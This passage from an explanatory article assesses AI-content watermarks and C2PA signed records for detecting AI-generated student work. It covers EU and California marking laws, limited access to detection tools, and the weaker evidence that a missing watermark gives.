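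A valid record is strong evidence of which software signed the file. Unlike a watermark, it doesn't depend on a statistical threshold, so a checker can't find a valid signature by chance. But the record is easy to remove. Anthropic says that converting a file to another format, re-saving it or taking a screenshot can remove the record. mvidmar, a personal newsletter, describes generating a picture with an OpenAI model in May 2026 and removing its C2PA record in three clicks. Companies can use both methods, as OpenAI does for images, so that a watermark may remain after someone removes the record.

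Websites and apps also have to preserve the record when they process an upload. C2PA had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, but The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* describes adoption as uneven. A university can avoid losing the record during an upload to another site by collecting the original file, which also helps video detectors, as long as its own submission system doesn't convert the video.

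Signed records can contain more personal information than a university needs. Masnick recounts a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in which a film-maker gives her name, email address and country when she installs C2PA software, and footage she shares anonymously could later identify her. A student who films a presentation at home could similarly reveal personal details if the file circulates outside the course.

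### The marking duties in Europe and California

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to ensure that its output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The requirement covers text, images, audio and video, and took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), systems already on the market before then had until 2 December to comply, so the grace period has only just ended. Article 50(2) exempts AI that merely assists with standard editing or doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied.

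Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced on 10 June. According to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*, one section covers marking and detection by providers, and the other covers people and organisations that use AI, who must label deepfakes and some text published on matters of public interest. An ordinary essay handed to a lecturer is not published in this sense, so the law gives the student no general duty to label it, and any such duty has to come from the university's own rules.

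In a May 2026 study, the European Commission assessed ways of marking text by how well they identify AI text, work across subjects, and resist editing and forgery, how easily people can check them, and whether one checker could work for all providers. It called the existing techniques promising. A shared checker matters a great deal to universities because, at present, Anthropic's key can't detect OpenAI's watermark, so a lecturer would have to consult each company separately.

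California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026, but it leaves out text. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI disclosure rules become operative* (2026) explains that it covers images, video and audio from services with more than one million monthly visitors or users. These services must put a hidden disclosure in the content, offer users a visible one, and provide a public detection tool. Mondaq's *New obligations under the California AI Transparency Act and companion chatbot law* adds that the visible label must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as technically feasible. However, the visible label appears only if the user asks for it, which a student faking a presentation would not do.

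*California Assembly Bill 853* requires large online platforms to check content for standard provenance data from 1 January 2027. From the same date, sites that offer AI systems for download must not knowingly distribute systems that lack the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of new cameras and other recording devices must let users add a hidden disclosure to what they record.

### Unmarked output and closed checkers

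Even with these laws, much AI text will reach universities unmarked. OpenAI is switching textGrain on by default only for ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in the EU. Businesses elsewhere that build on its models can choose to use it. A student in Manchester or Melbourne may get unmarked text from ChatGPT but marked text from Claude. Students can also run a downloadable model on their own computers without the watermarking step. In spring 2026, mvidmar cited an analysis that found adequate watermarking in only 38% of 50 widely used AI systems. That figure is second-hand and predates the new duties, but it suggests that students had many alternatives.

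Access to the text checkers is limited too. OpenAI accepts applications only from researchers and expert organisations, and says it is keeping its checker off the public web because of missed watermarks and false positives. Anthropic's checker is in private preview, but educational organisations can apply. Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed record, and OpenAI's tools for images and audio are public. As with Turnitin's scores, limiting access to the text checkers at least stops students from editing their work until the result changes.

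A missing watermark is very weak evidence of honest work. Suppose 200 of 1,000 essays are AI-generated, half of them by a model that adds a watermark. Suppose also that students leave half of the watermarked essays unchanged and replace a quarter of the words in the rest. At OpenAI's detection rates, the checker would find about 55 of the watermarked essays. About 15% of the remaining 945 essays would still be AI-generated, compared with 20% before the check.

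### Why video is easier to mark than text

Watermarking suits video better than text, mainly because people edit the two differently. Students routinely rewrite sentences in their essays, and every changed word removes some of the watermark. They usually trim or compress a video and rarely redraw it, and a well-designed watermark can survive that because its signal is spread across many pixels and frames. CREATe, a British research centre, similarly says that cutting a watermark out of a picture or video tends to leave traces, while people continually edit and combine text.

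A mark is also often easier to interpret in video than in text. If a student is supposed to appear in person and a generator's mark covers the whole picture, the panel has good reason to doubt the performance. It still needs to rule out permitted uses, such as a generated background or automatic dubbing, because a mark may show only that AI processed part of the file.

Even a strong watermark doesn't help if the software never adds one, though, and someone planning to impersonate a student can choose face-swapping software that doesn't. On a live call, there may be no finished file to carry a signed record, and the calling software's compression could weaken any watermark in the picture.

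Signed records may be more useful for showing that a recording is real. 小寺 (2026), in *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報*, describes C2PA's role shifting this way as fake footage becomes harder to recognise. A university could ask every student to record with an approved app that signs the file immediately. Every honest submission should then have a record, so a missing one would be a reason to ask questions. Students with unsuitable phones would need to borrow a device or present in person.

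Even then, the signature shows only what the app received. A student could point the camera at a screen playing a deepfake, or feed generated video into the app if it accepts input from other software. If the student reads out an AI-written script, the script's text watermark could in principle survive in a transcript. A ten-minute talk at 130 words a minute is about 1,300 words, far more than the passages in OpenAI's tests. But every improvised phrase and transcription error would weaken the watermark, just as synonyms do in an essay.
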